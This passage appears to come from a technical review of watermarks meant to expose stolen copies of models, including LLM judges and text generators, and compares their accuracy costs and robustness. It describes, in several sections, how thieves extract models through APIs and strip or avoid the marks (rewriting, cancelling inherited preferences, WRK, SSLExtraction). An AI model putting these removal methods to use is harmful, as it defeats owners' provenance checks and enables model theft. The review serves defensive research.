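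This is mostly because *JudgeStealer* asks the judge for a grade from 1 to 10 and trains the copy on that number. If the API also returns an explanation, the attack stores it but does not use it as the main training signal, so a watermark in the wording has almost no way to reach the copy. The attack also needs few queries, with a budget of 600 in one test, whereas the copies in the TextSeal experiment trained on thousands of long solutions.

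Grades are also a poor place to hide a word-choice watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), which describes the version of SynthID the company is adding to Claude, explains that the method needs places where several words would do equally well. "2 + 2 =" has only one good answer, so the watermark has nothing to change, and most computer code leaves it little room. A grade is one short number that the judge should get right, so it also leaves little room. Anthropic presents its watermark as a way to identify text, not as a defence against copying, but a thief who trained on Claude's essays would be much more exposed to detection than one who trained on its grades.

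The copies' scores might still contain a faint trace of the watermark. In both cases they are about 0.8 higher than the scores for copies of an unmarked judge, which were −1.02 and −1.11. The difference could be weak transfer or noise, and the scores are far below the detection threshold of 4.

### Putting the signal in the grade

The owner of a judge, a model that grades answers, can put a watermark in its grades. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Radioactive Feedback*, consider a company that trains its own model, the student, on grades from somebody else's judge. The student writes every answer and the judge returns only a number from 0 to 100, so no text from the judge enters the training data. Training pushes the student towards higher grades.

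The judge's owner secretly registers a preferred option for each of several harmless features. Some are surface habits, such as using single or double quotation marks in code, or "So" or "Therefore" before a conclusion. Others are methods, such as solving a problem from the top down or from the bottom up. If an answer earns at least 60 points on its merits, the judge adds 5 points when it has the registered option and subtracts 5 when it has the opposite one. Two answers worth 80 points can therefore receive 85 and 75, and the student drifts towards the registered options.

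The adjustment can change the gap between two answers by at most 10 points, so it can't reverse a larger difference in quality. For example, a disfavoured answer graded 80 and a favoured one graded 65 become 75 and 70. In an idealised model of the training, the adjustment multiplies the odds of the favoured answer over an equally good disfavoured one by $e^{10/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty for moving away from the student's original behaviour. The real training rescales the grades, so this formula shows only the direction of the effect.

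With one registered preference, students gave the favoured form 6 to 65 percentage points more often than students trained on unmarked grades. With four preferences at once, the average shift ranged from 7.6 to 15.4 points across nine pairings of student and judge. The students' ability on the task barely changed, rising slightly in most settings. The preferences also appeared on test problems from collections not used in training.

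To detect the mark, Li and colleagues give a model a set of problems and score each answer $+1$ if it is correct and has the registered feature, $-1$ if it is correct and has the opposite feature, and 0 otherwise. They compare the model's average score with those of 100 reference models trained without the marked grades. All eight marked students scored above every reference model, so each had a p-value of 1/101, the smallest possible with 100 reference models. Stronger evidence would require training more reference models. None of 40 models from other families crossed the threshold.

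Ordinary further training left the signal detectable, though it weakened the surface habits more than the problem-solving methods. Training aimed at the watermark weakened the signal more. In the setting where the shift had been 15.4 points, training on a balanced mix of both forms cut it to 7.2, and rewarding the opposite preferences cut it to 1.8. To do this, a thief would first have to work out which features carry the code.

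This watermark would put a signal into the data that *JudgeStealer* collects, although neither paper tests the combination. It might not work on that judge without changes, because five points out of 100 is half a point on a scale of 1 to 10, and a judge that returns whole numbers would often round it away.

### Removing an inherited watermark

The positive results above mostly involve thieves who train on whatever the API returns. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, tested thieves who try to avoid the watermark. One attack rewrites the source model's text before training, and another cancels the copy's inherited word preferences as it generates text. A targeted form of rewriting and the cancelling method both eliminated the watermark, and cancelling did so with little computation while preserving what the copy had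 learned. Long texts can therefore pass the signal to a copy, but a thief who tries to remove it apparently can.

Watermarks also transfer between image generators. *BitMark* (2025) describes a watermark for generators that produce images as sequences of bits. After a second generator of the same design was trained on marked images, the test detected the watermark in 99.7% of its images, with a 1% false alarm rate. For a generator of a different kind, the figure was 98.9%.

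The idea that generated text could mark the models trained on it goes back to *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). It found that fine-tuning on watermarked text leaves a trace that a test can identify with high confidence, while text without a watermark leaves traces that are hard to detect in realistic conditions. The later studies found the same, provided the thief trains on the text itself.

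### Services that return embedding vectors

Some APIs return an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, which customers use for search and sorting. A thief can collect texts and their vectors and train a copy to reproduce them. A vector can carry much more signal than a class name. *JudgeStealer* describes a scheme called GuardEmb, which slightly shifts the vectors of texts that contain chosen tokens and trains a second network, the verifier, to recognise the shift. A copy trained on these vectors learns to shift them too, so the owner can send the suspect service texts with those tokens and run the verifier on the results. This test requires access to the vectors, so it doesn't work on a thief who sells only search results. A thief could also apply the same secret rotation to all the vectors, which preserves the distances between them and therefore the search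 results. The verifier would then receive unfamiliar numbers, although an owner with enough ordinary texts could probably work out the rotation and undo it.

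## How much clean accuracy do these watermarks cost?

All three families change either how the owner trains the model or what the API returns, and either change can make the answers worse for honest customers. Published figures for the accuracy loss are hard to compare because their baselines differ. Some papers compare the marked model with one that already carries a simpler watermark, and others start from a weak unmarked model.

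The table therefore gives the baseline for each figure. *ComMark* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes triggers made by discarding fine image detail, as JPEG compression does. Its comparison with older schemes adds a third set of figures for the margin scheme. The "normally trained" model in Kim and colleagues' rows comes from their test of dataset inference, a method that checks a suspect model for traces of the owner's training data and adds no watermark.

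| Scheme | Task | Measured by | Baseline | Marked model | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | Average of six tasks | Jia and colleagues | Plain watermark | – | 0.81 |
| EWE | CIFAR-10 | Xiao and colleagues | Unmarked, 93.55% | 91.98% | 1.57 |
| EWE | CIFAR-10 | Kim and colleagues | Normally trained, 92.03% | 86.10% | 5.93 |
| MEA-Defender | CIFAR-10 | Yang and colleagues in *ComMark* | Unmarked, 89.79% | 88.89% | 0.90 |
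| MEA-Defender | CIFAR-10 | Xiao and colleagues | Unmarked, 93.55% | 85.93% | 7.62 |
| Class-feature | CIFAR-10 | Xiao and colleagues | Unmarked, 93.55% | 93.26% | 0.29 |
| Class-feature | ImageNette | Xiao and colleagues | Unmarked, 88.12% | 85.42% | 2.70 |
| Margin | CIFAR-10 | Yang and colleagues in *ComMark* | Unmarked, 89.79% | 87.84% | 1.95 |
| Margin | CIFAR-10 | Kim and colleagues | Plain watermark, 93.10% | 87.81% | 5.29 |
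| Margin | CIFAR-10 | Xiao and colleagues | Unmarked, 93.55% | 73.77% | 19.78 |
| Margin | CIFAR-100 | Yang and colleagues in *ComMark* | Unmarked, 66.09% | 64.39% | 1.70 |
| Margin | CIFAR-100 | Kim and colleagues | Normally trained, 70.97% | 62.13% | 8.84 |
| CosWM | CIFAR-10 | Charette and colleagues | Average of ten unmarked models | – | Tuned to stay within 1 |
| DAWN | Image datasets | Szyller and colleagues | Same model without false answers | – | 0.03 to 0.5 |

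### What EWE's 0.81 points measure

The 0.81-point figure is the difference between EWE and a model with a plain watermark, averaged over these six tasks:

| Task | Plain watermark | EWE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.03% | 98.91% | 0.12 |
| Clothing images | 90.48% | 90.31% | 0.17 |
| Spoken words | 98.11% | 97.50% | 0.61 |
| Clothing images, residual network | 91.64% | 88.33% | 3.31 |
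| CIFAR-10 | 85.82% | 85.41% | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.11% | 53.85% | 0.26 |

The residual network accounts for two thirds of the total accuracy loss. Without it, the average loss is 0.31 points. On both CIFAR datasets, the difference is smaller than the variation between runs, which was one to two points.

This comparison leaves out the accuracy lost to the plain watermark itself. Jia and colleagues note in an appendix that on CIFAR-100, as the number of classes grows, accuracy with either EWE or the plain watermark falls well below that of an unmarked model. The 0.26-point gap on CIFAR-100 is therefore between two models that have both lost accuracy.

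Other papers give a rough idea of the missing part, the accuracy lost to a plain watermark. On CIFAR-10, this loss was zero in Xiao and colleagues' test of a blended pattern, 0.73 points in Mei and colleagues' test of printed text, and 1.26 to 1.57 points in *ComMark*'s tests of abstract paintings and printed text. Adding EWE's 0.41 points gives a total loss between 0.4 and 2 points. The direct measurement of 1.57 points is within that range.

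Kim and colleagues found a much larger accuracy loss when they ran EWE's published code on a 34-layer residual network. Their EWE model was 5.93 percentage points less accurate than the normally trained model on CIFAR-10 and 15.86 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. EWE needs its settings tuned for each dataset, and residual networks are hard to entangle, so an owner who applies the scheme without much tuning may lose several times as much accuracy as Jia and colleagues reported. Jia and colleagues also started with weaker CIFAR models. Their CIFAR-100 baseline was 17 points less accurate than Kim and colleagues' normally trained model, which left less accuracy for the watermark to reduce.

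### Two, five or twenty points for a wide margin

In two of the three CIFAR-10 measurements of the margin scheme, the marked models have nearly the same accuracy, 87.81% and 87.84%. The measured losses are 5.3 and 2.0 points because the unmarked baselines reach 93.10% and 89.79%. The first baseline is a 34-layer network trained for 200 passes through the data, and the second is an 18-layer network trained for 100. An owner who can reach 93% without a watermark loses about five points, and the two-point loss applies only to an owner who would have stopped at 90%.

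As with EWE, the 93.10% baseline is a model with a plain watermark, but here that choice makes the accuracy drop look larger. Compared with Kim and colleagues' normally trained model, which reached 92.03%, the drop would be 4.22 points. A plain watermark should not improve accuracy, so the two baselines probably differ by chance or in some training detail. On CIFAR-100 the drop was 8.84 points, and the marked model's accuracy varied by more than four points between runs.

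The third measurement, 73.77%, is far below the other two. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to a clash between the margin scheme and data augmentation, a standard way to improve accuracy on new images. Augmentation alters the training images slightly on every pass, for example by shifting them a few pixels or mirroring them, while keeping their labels. This teaches the network that a shifted or mirrored truck is still a truck.

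They do not explain the clash, but the training loss suggests how it could arise. The scheme protects each trigger against changes of up to five brightness levels per pixel. Shifting an image by one pixel can change it far more, for example by 120 levels where a pixel of brightness 60 sits next to one of 180. Suppose a trigger is an image of a truck that the owner has labelled "bird". If the owner augments the triggers, the network has to label every shifted and mirrored version "bird", each with its own margin, and many more real trucks end up near one of them. If the owner augments only the ordinary images, the network has to learn from thousands of trucks that position does not matter, and also that one truck in one exact position is a bird. Dropping augmentation removes the conflict but makes the network less accurate on new images.

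Xiao and colleagues seem to have dropped augmentation, because they report that accuracy rose from 73.77% to 82.50% when a later round of fine-tuning reintroduced it. That fine-tuning was part of an attack that also erased the watermark, which could itself have restored some accuracy. However, two other attacks in the same test erased the watermark completely and left accuracy at 71.31% and 73.15%. If those attacks did not use augmentation, erasing the watermark does little for accuracy by itself, and augmentation better explains the recovery.

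The trigger counts also suggest that most of the 19.78-point loss did not come from the watermark's requirements. Kim and colleagues used 100 triggers and lost 5.29 points, which is about 530 of the 10,000 test images, or five per trigger. Xiao and colleagues used ten triggers, so each would have had to cause nearly 200 additional test errors. Their result is still a fair warning to an owner who depends on augmentation, but it is a poor estimate of the accuracy lost to a wide margin.

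### Where the accuracy goes

A margin watermark lowers clean accuracy because the wide region around each mislabelled trigger also includes some ordinary images. The more the triggers conflict with the task, the more accuracy the model loses. Kim and colleagues also tried triggers made by averaging several images from different classes and giving the blend a random wrong label. The source model's clean accuracy was 79.28% with two images per blend and 44.80% with five. A blend of a horse and a truck labelled "deer" conflicts with both the horse and truck classes, and a blend of five images can conflict with half of the ten classes.

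Further ordinary training can recover some of the lost accuracy. After 100 more passes, the margin-marked model's accuracy rose from 87.81% to 90.64%, making up more than half of the loss, and the model still gave the owner's answer on 82.33% of the triggers. Kim and colleagues ran this training to simulate an attack by someone who had stolen the model file. An owner could do the same, but the researchers did not test whether the weakened watermark would then transfer to a copy.

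Much of the accuracy drop in entangled watermarks comes from the training loss used to make the representations of watermark and ordinary data overlap. Xiao and colleagues trained the same made-up class with different extra losses. With no extra loss, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.70%, slightly above the unmarked model. Adding the soft nearest neighbour loss from EWE reduced it to 90.13%. Their own loss, which aligns only the average representations of the two groups, gave 93.31%.

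The soft nearest neighbour loss reduces accuracy more because it rises only when individual triggers mix with individual task images, which disturbs the representations the classifier relies on. Xiao and colleagues add that EWE adjusts the loss's temperatures during training, which makes it harder to balance overlap against accuracy. Jia and colleagues saw a slight gain in accuracy when they did not entangle every layer, and entangling only the last layers seemed to be enough to create the overlap.

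Another reason class-feature watermarks lower clean accuracy so little is that their examples come from outside the task, so the network does not have to give a wrong answer to anything a customer would normally send. Accuracy fell by 0.14 to 0.35 points on four of the five tasks and by 2.70 points on the fifth, ImageNette. Xiao and colleagues attribute the larger drop to ImageNette's higher image resolution, which they say amplifies the effect of entanglement on the task. The watermark examples also made up 1.5% of the training data for ImageNette, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% for the other tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

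### Trading accuracy for a stronger signal

Most of these schemes have a setting that controls the strength of the watermark, so a reported drop in accuracy applies only to the setting used. In EWE the main setting is $\kappa$, the weight of entanglement in the training loss. When $\kappa$ was around 10, accuracy was close to that of an unmarked model and the watermark success rate was about 40%. Larger values brought the success rate close to 100% but significantly reduced accuracy.

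Jia and colleagues also trained many models with randomly chosen settings and plotted accuracy against watermark success. On clothing images, weakening the watermark further recovered less and less accuracy near the top of the accuracy range. On spoken words, many models had almost no watermark, but a few combined a strong watermark with nearly full accuracy. The averages in the table assume the owner has found settings like those.

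In CosWM, $\varepsilon$ sets the height of the wave in the returned probabilities. Charette and colleagues tried values from 0.025 to 0.2 and required the marked models' accuracy to stay within 1% of the unmarked average. Because the experiment imposed this limit, it does not show how much accuracy an owner would lose with a stronger watermark. In a harder test, in which the thieves also used true labels, accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ fell outside the limit. The loss was negligible on clothing images.

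Accuracy loss rises with $\varepsilon$ because the wave can push the target class past another class that leads it by less than $2\varepsilon$. That limit is 0.10 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ but 0.40 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which affects many more images. Training with the wave switched on lets the network compensate by making its correct answers more confident, which probably keeps the measured loss small.

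Clean accuracy counts only the top answer, so it doesn't measure how much CosWM distorts the probabilities customers receive. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an original probability of 0.90 for the target class can become anything from 0.64 to 0.93, depending on where the image falls on the secret line. A customer who only wants a label may never notice, but a clinic that sends every case below 0.80 to a doctor would get different decisions for equally clear cases.

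DAWN's accuracy loss is the easiest to predict because the owner chooses what share of the answers to falsify. If a model is 94.7% accurate and the API falsifies 0.5% of its answers, accuracy falls by at most 0.47 points, because some of the altered answers were already wrong. That is close to the top of the range Szyller and colleagues report. Falsifying a smaller share reduces the loss but yields fewer triggers. To collect 100 triggers, the owner must falsify 0.1% of the answers if the thief sends 100,000 queries, and 0.5% if the thief sends 20,000.

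DAWN gives all clients false answers at the same rate because it cannot distinguish thieves from customers. These errors are permanent, and the full design extends them to slightly altered versions of the same input, so an honest customer who retakes a photograph may get the same mistake. The published tests left out this extension, so its effect on customers is unknown.

### When the copy is better than the original

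A model with a margin-based watermark can be less accurate than the copies stolen from it. In Kim and colleagues' main test, the copies beat the source model by about 3 to 5 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the source model reached 62.13% accuracy and the copies reached between 67.66% and 70.65%.

These thieves queried the source model with the owner's own training images, a choice that Kim and colleagues made because it is the strongest attack on the watermark. It also helps the copy's accuracy a great deal, as other experiments on CIFAR-10 show:

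| Scheme and study | What the thief used for queries | Source model | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, Kim and colleagues | Owner's images, soft labels | 87.81% | 91.17% |
| Margin, Kim and colleagues | Owner's images, hard labels | 87.81% | 91.88% |
| Margin, Kim and colleagues | Owner's images, soft labels and true labels | 87.81% | 93.05% |
| Margin, Kim and colleagues | House numbers, soft labels | 87.81% | 63.99% |
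| Margin, Xiao and colleagues | 5% of the owner's images, plus ImageNet | 73.77% | 71.32% |
| EWE, Jia and colleagues | Owner's images | 85.41% | 81.78% |
| EWE, Xiao and colleagues | 5% of the owner's images, plus ImageNet | 91.98% | 89.15% |
| Class-feature, Xiao and colleagues | 5% of the owner's images, plus ImageNet | 93.26% | 89.29% |

Only thieves with the full set of the owner's images made copies more accurate than the owner's model. The cleanest comparison is a smaller experiment by Kim and colleagues, where the source model was 84.14% accurate. A soft-label copy reached 86.62% with the owner's images and 80.10% with images from elsewhere. In *ComMark*'s extraction tests, the best copy of the margin-marked CIFAR-10 model was only 59.51% accurate.

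Access to the owner's images does not fully explain this, because Jia and colleagues' thief also had them, and the stolen copy was still less accurate than the owner's model on every task. The gap was less than one point on four tasks, 3.63 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.23 points on CIFAR-100. The margin scheme seems to cause errors that copying removes. Its errors on ordinary images cluster around 100 scattered triggers, and a new network trained on the model's answers can learn the broad pattern without reproducing every local exception. Hard-label copies were more accurate than soft-label ones on both datasets, which fits this explanation because hard labels do not include the source model's distorted probabilities.

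The accuracy loss from entanglement seems to pass to the copy more fully. In the residual-network test on clothing images, a copy of the EWE model reached 88.27% accuracy, while a copy of the plainly marked model reached 91.05%. The copy lost 2.78 points, compared with 3.31 for the owner's model. This is better for the owner, since both models get worse by about the same amount.

The most accurate copy, at 93.05%, is the least worrying because the thief had the owner's images and their true labels, and ordinary training on that data gives between 92% and 93%. A thief with the images but not the labels is a more serious threat, for instance when the photographs are public and the owner paid experts to label them. That thief gets a model that is 91% to 92% accurate, while the owner sells one that is 88% accurate.

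### Larger tasks and longer training

In Xiao and colleagues' ImageNette tests, the unmarked model's accuracy was 88.12%. EWE lowered it by 1.70 points, class-feature watermarks by 2.70, the margin scheme by 12.11 and MEA-Defender by 13.76. A plain blended pattern, which had not lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, lowered it by 5.53 points. ImageNette has larger photographs than CIFAR-10, but only 9,469 training images from ten ImageNet classes, while ImageNet has about 1.3 million from a thousand classes.

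All of these watermarks except the margin scheme reduced accuracy more than they did on CIFAR-10, by an additional 0.1 to 6 points, even though the number of classes was no higher. Jia and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 suggest that the accuracy loss from both EWE and plain watermarks would grow with the number of classes, so the small losses measured on ten classes are weak evidence about a model with a thousand.

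Stronger watermarks, such as EWE with its extra batches, also take longer to train. *ComMark* adds altered copies of half the training data on every pass, so that the watermark tolerates cropping, noise and similar changes. By a rough count from its settings, the margin scheme adds 150 image passes to each training step, because each of 25 triggers goes through the network five times to find the worst change and once more to train on it. If an ordinary batch holds 128 images, this slightly more than doubles the work per step. The rehearsal methods, which train against a simulated thief, need even more computation. Owners also have to search for good settings, and each trial means training another model.

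Class-feature watermarks add very little computation, because their extra losses involve only a small batch of watermark examples. CosWM adds a short formula to the training loss. DAWN leaves the owner's training unchanged but makes the thief's training longer, because the thief's network has to memorise the false answers. In Szyller and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a copy needed about 100 passes through the data to become accurate, while the same network needed 10 without the watermark.

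## How much of the signal survives when other researchers copy the model?

Most of the survival rates in the earlier sections come from the watermarks' designers, who picked the thief's queries, the network and the settings, and knew how to tune their own schemes. Other groups have since run the same schemes and got some very different results. The margin scheme did much worse in one outside test than in its designers' own, while EWE did much better than its designers had reported.

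### Eleven schemes, none of them robust

Lukas and colleagues tested eleven watermarks, including EWE, frontier stitching and DAWN, on a common test bench using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their attacks drew on 29 methods for removing a watermark or deriving a new model from an existing one. For most of the watermarks, the designers had not said whether their robustness claims covered model extraction.

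Each test is treated as a game in which the owner picks the watermark settings that hold up best and the attacker picks the attack settings that do the most damage. An attack succeeds if the resulting model is about as accurate as the source model and its match with the owner's signal falls below the scheme's threshold. A scheme counts as robust only if the owner can choose settings that defeat every attack.

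No scheme passed. No single attack removed every watermark either, but combinations of attacks removed all eleven and left accurate models behind.

This does not show that copying alone erases every watermark, because many of the attacks change the model's parameters, which a thief with only API access does not have. But a thief who has extracted a copy can attack the copy's parameters, so keeping the source model behind an API protects the owner less than it seems to. The study came before the margin scheme, MEA-Defender and class-feature watermarks, so it provides no direct evidence about them.

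### The margin scheme: 82% or 10%?

The margin-based scheme has the most puzzling results. Kim and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 copies matched 51% to 82% of the watermark labels, depending on the training method. In Xiao and colleagues' test, copies matched 10%, the same rate they measured for unmarked models.

Two other groups have reported results for the scheme. Li and colleagues used it as a comparison for MAT. *Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack* (Luan, Tan and colleagues, February 2026) reports results for five existing extraction methods against the scheme. In every row below, the copy has the same design as the source model.

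| Test on CIFAR-10 | Residual network | Thief's queries | Labels | Copy accuracy | Success rate in copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 34 layers | Owner's training images | Soft | 91.17% | 82.00% |
| Kim and colleagues | 34 layers | Owner's training images | Hard | 91.88% | 51.33% |
| Li and colleagues | 18 layers | Other CIFAR-10 images | Soft | 86.51% | 46% |
| Li and colleagues | 18 layers | Other CIFAR-10 images | Hard | 84.45% | 10% |
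| Xiao and colleagues | 18 layers | 5% of the owner's images, plus ImageNet | Not stated | 70.58% to 71.32% | 10% |
| Luan and colleagues | 50 layers | Whole training set | Hard | 82.12% to 91.88% | 51.33% to 58.22% |

The type of label probably matters most. In both studies that tried soft and hard labels, the result was much lower with hard ones, falling from 82% to 51% in one and from 46% to 10% in the other. If the attacker in Xiao and colleagues' study received only hard labels, their 10% would match Li and colleagues' hard-label result for a network of the same depth.

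The thief's images could explain some of the rest. Rates were above 50% when the thief had the owner's training images and lower when the thief had other images. This fits the finding by Zhu and colleagues that about a third of the watermark transfers through the source model's mistakes on its training images, since a thief with other images never sees those mistakes.

However, unfamiliar images did little harm in some of Kim and colleagues' tests. House-number queries carried 72% of the mark into the copy. In another test, which used blends of two images as triggers, CIFAR-100 queries carried over 89% of the mark, compared with 67% for CIFAR-10 queries. Li and colleagues got 39% with house numbers, not far below their 46%. Their copy was 82.53% accurate on CIFAR-10, while Kim and colleagues' house-number copy was only 63.99% accurate, so the two groups probably ran slightly different tests.

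The number of triggers also differed. Kim and colleagues and Li and colleagues each used 100, but Xiao and colleagues used ten, although they say that they followed the original set-up. With ten triggers, a single match is already 10%, so the measurement is coarse. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain their low match rate. If each trigger had an independent 46% chance of surviving, a copy would match one or none of the ten only about 2% of the time, and Xiao and colleagues averaged five runs. More plausibly, ten triggers disturb fewer ordinary images than 100 do, which leaves less of the watermark for a thief to pick up.

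Xiao and colleagues also found the margin scheme incompatible with data augmentation, and their source model was only 73.77% accurate. Their copies agreed with that model on 85% to 87% of test images. Kim and colleagues had found that copies that reproduce the decision boundary more precisely also keep more of the watermark, so looser copies should lose more of it. But looser copying can't fully explain the loss, because Xiao and colleagues' copies of MEA-Defender agreed with their source model even less often, on 82% to 84% of test images, and kept nearly all of the watermark.

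Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the margin triggers overlapping too little with the task's representations. That may be true of their source model, but that model had a tenth of the usual number of triggers and was 14 points less accurate than the original.

No study has changed these conditions one at a time on the same source model, so the cause of the gap is unsettled. But the rows with separate images and hard labels describe a fairly ordinary theft, so an owner should plan for a figure closer to 10% than to 82%.

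### Why EWE and MEA-Defender did better for outsiders

EWE and MEA-Defender both had higher watermark success rates in Xiao and colleagues' copies than in their designers' own. For EWE, Jia and colleagues reported 18.74% in their CIFAR-10 copies, after subtracting accidental matches, while Xiao and colleagues measured 99.65% and 99.32% with their two extraction methods. MEA-Defender's rate rose from 71.05% in its designers' test to 99.20% and 99.14%.

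The size of the trigger set probably explains most of the EWE difference. Kim and colleagues gave every scheme 100 triggers, and their EWE source model learned only 26.88% of them, about as few as Jia and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 model did. Xiao and colleagues made the EWE triggers 5% of the training data, or about 2,500 images, and their source model learned 99.88%. In the same comparison, MEA-Defender got 10%, or about 5,000 images, and the margin scheme got ten images, so the ranking partly reflects how many triggers each scheme had. An owner can't just give the margin scheme thousands of triggers, because Kim and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell with more than 100.

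The high rates fell on ImageNette, a harder task. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, copies of EWE models matched about 60% of their triggers, and copies of MEA-Defender models matched between 68% and 73%. Copies of margin-watermarked models matched none.

EWE also survives poorly when the thief has true labels. In Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the copies repeated 51.01% of the marked answers with soft labels and 36.05% with hard labels, but only 1.64% when the thief mixed in true labels. The first two rates are higher than the source model's own 26.88%, which is odd for a signal inherited from that model. Perhaps the source model left many triggers just on the wrong side of a decision boundary, and a small shift during copying moved them across it.

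Lv and colleagues, who designed MEA-Defender, said that its watermark does not survive when the API returns only hard labels. Luan and colleagues found that it partly survives. They assumed an attacker who sees only hard labels, and on CIFAR-10 four of the five existing extraction methods left between 45.40% and 67.72% of the watermark, while the fifth left 27.50%.

### Copies made to leave the watermark behind

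The attackers described so far tried to make an accurate copy and did nothing to avoid the watermark. Luan and colleagues also designed an extraction method, SSLExtraction, to learn the task without the watermark. It left about 6% of the watermark or less in every test below. The "ordinary copies" column gives the range across the five existing methods.

| Task and scheme | Source model | Unmarked models | Ordinary copies | Watermark-avoiding copy | Accuracy: source, then avoiding copy |
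|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, margin | 100% | 0.64% | 51.33% to 58.22% | 5.39% | 87.81%, 88.02% |
| CIFAR-10, EWE | 26.88% | 0.52% | 6.08% to 36.05% | 5.50% | 86.10%, 88.74% |
| CIFAR-10, MEA-Defender | 100% | 1.40% | 27.50% to 67.72% | 2.33% | 86.08%, 87.47% |
| ImageNet, margin | 100% | 4.62% | 31.12% to 47.35% | 5.37% | 70.06%, 68.37% |
| ImageNet, EWE | 96.50% | 2.87% | 38.14% to 45.30% | 3.96% | 73.91%, 70.61% |
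| ImageNet, MEA-Defender | 97.99% | 3.86% | 16.60% to 42.30% | 5.84% | 70.29%, 69.79% |

On CIFAR-10, a thief can make a copy without the watermark and lose no accuracy. On ImageNet, the copy loses between half a point and just over three points. Copies of MAT-watermarked models matched 44.49% of the triggers on CIFAR-10, but unmarked models matched 45.40%, so no detectable signal remained.

The EWE row for CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about removal because the source model had hardly learned the watermark. One of the existing extraction methods also left only 6.08%, without trying to avoid the watermark. The ImageNet row is more useful because the source model had learned 96.50% of the triggers. Ordinary copies kept around 40%, and the copy made to avoid the watermark kept 3.96%.

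Changing the architecture did not restore the margin-based watermark. Luan and colleagues paired five source architectures with five copy architectures, and the watermark success rate stayed between 5.4% and 6.2% in all 25 combinations. Their method also worked beyond images. Copies of MEA-Defender models for news articles and spoken words repeated 2.54% and 3.86% of the marked answers, respectively.

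They also tried DAWN, and copies that used between 500 and 5,000 queries repeated 12% to 15% of its marked answers. At the 0.5% rate that DAWN's designers suggest, 500 queries would return only two or three false answers, so this result may reflect how few triggers a copier collects with so few queries more than it reflects removal of the watermark.

With unlabelled images like the owner's, a copy reached 83.15% accuracy after only 500 queries and repeated 2.85% of the marked answers. With only general photographs, a copy reached 67.15% accuracy after the same number of queries. DAWN and rules that flag heavy users both work less well when a thief needs few queries.

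These tests may favour the new method because, in the main comparison, the thief queried the whole training set. The triggers in the margin scheme and MAT are relabelled images from the task's data, so if some were among the queries, the ordinary copies would have been trained directly on the marked answers. Luan and colleagues credit part of their success to collecting fewer triggers, which suggests that their query pool contained some. A thief with separate images would never see them, and the ordinary copies might then have kept less of the mark to begin with.

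### Figures that match earlier papers

Luan and colleagues say they used the same 50-layer network throughout and ran every watermark with its official code, but several of their results match those in older papers to the second decimal place.

For EWE on CIFAR-10, the source model's accuracy (86.10%) and success rate (26.88%) match the figures Kim and colleagues published, as do the hard-label copy's accuracy (82.22%) and success rate (36.05%). For the margin scheme, the source model's 87.81% and the plain copy's 91.88% also match. Kim and colleagues used a 34-layer network.

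Two more entries match results from Li and colleagues, who got 87.90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the MAT source model, an 18-layer network, and 70.06% on ImageNet for the margin source model, a transformer trained on half the data.

Accuracy in Kim and colleagues' tests usually varied by about half a point between runs, so a fresh run would match a given figure to two decimals at most about one time in a hundred. There are eight such matches, with different networks, so Luan and colleagues almost certainly carried these numbers over.

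The 36.05% for ordinary EWE copies repeats Kim and colleagues' result, so it is not independent confirmation. The source of the margin range is less clear. The plain copy's accuracy is Kim and colleagues' figure, but its success rate is 57.56%, not their 51.33%. The table does list 51.33% beside a different extraction method, which could be chance or a transcription error. The other three methods gave 52.30%, 53.68% and 58.22%, and these have no obvious earlier source.

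The older papers contain no equivalent results for the watermark-avoiding copies, so these are presumably new measurements. The accuracy comparison is less reliable. If the 87.81% is the accuracy of Kim and colleagues' model, it is not the accuracy of the model that Luan and colleagues' thief copied. There are other signs of careless record-keeping, such as the same five accuracy figures appearing in two tables for copies that supposedly relied on different image collections.

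The main finding is still believable because the success rate fell to a few per cent across different schemes, datasets and kinds of input. But it comes from one group, so an independent replication with newly trained source models would be very useful.

### Stripping the mark from a finished copy

A thief can also try to remove the watermark after copying the model. Xiao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with WRK, an attack designed to erase entangled watermarks, assuming the thief has the copy's parameters and 5% of the owner's training data. WRK cut the watermark success rate in copies from 99.65% to 5.88% for EWE and from 99.20% to 4.76% for MEA-Defender, and the copies lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The final rate for EWE is below the 17.53% that unmarked models score on the same triggers.

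In the first experiment, the watermark transferred almost perfectly to the copy, but one more round of training removed almost all of it. An owner would have found a very strong match only by testing the copy before that extra training.

Some older removal methods also weakened entangled watermarks in copied models, although Xiao and colleagues present WRK as necessary because eight earlier methods fail against them. One of the eight, FST, reduced EWE to 5.31% and MEA-Defender to 5.20%, about as far as WRK did. Two others brought EWE down to about 10%. The remaining five left at least 81% of it in place, so a thief without WRK would have needed some luck in choosing a method.

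### How class-feature watermarks held up

Xiao and colleagues then used the same attack on copies of models with their own class-feature watermark. The first two columns of results use their two-label measure, and the last column counts only the owner's label.

| Task | MExMI copy after removal, two labels | ActiveThief copy after removal, two labels | After removal, owner's label only |
|---|---|---|---|
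| CIFAR-10 | 79.33% | 74.67% | 65.60% |
| CIFAR-100 images in 20 broad classes | 70.67% | 64.67% | 56.00% |
| ImageNette | 76.67% | 73.33% | 61.33% |
| DBpedia (text) | 88.72% | 80.64% | 73.45% |
| Speech Commands | 82.12% | 79.35% | 70.12% |

The paper reports a success rate of at least 70.15% after both extraction and removal, but the table lists 64.67% for the ActiveThief copy on the 20-class task. If "success rate" refers only to the owner's label, four of the five tasks fall below 70.15%, and the lowest is 56%.

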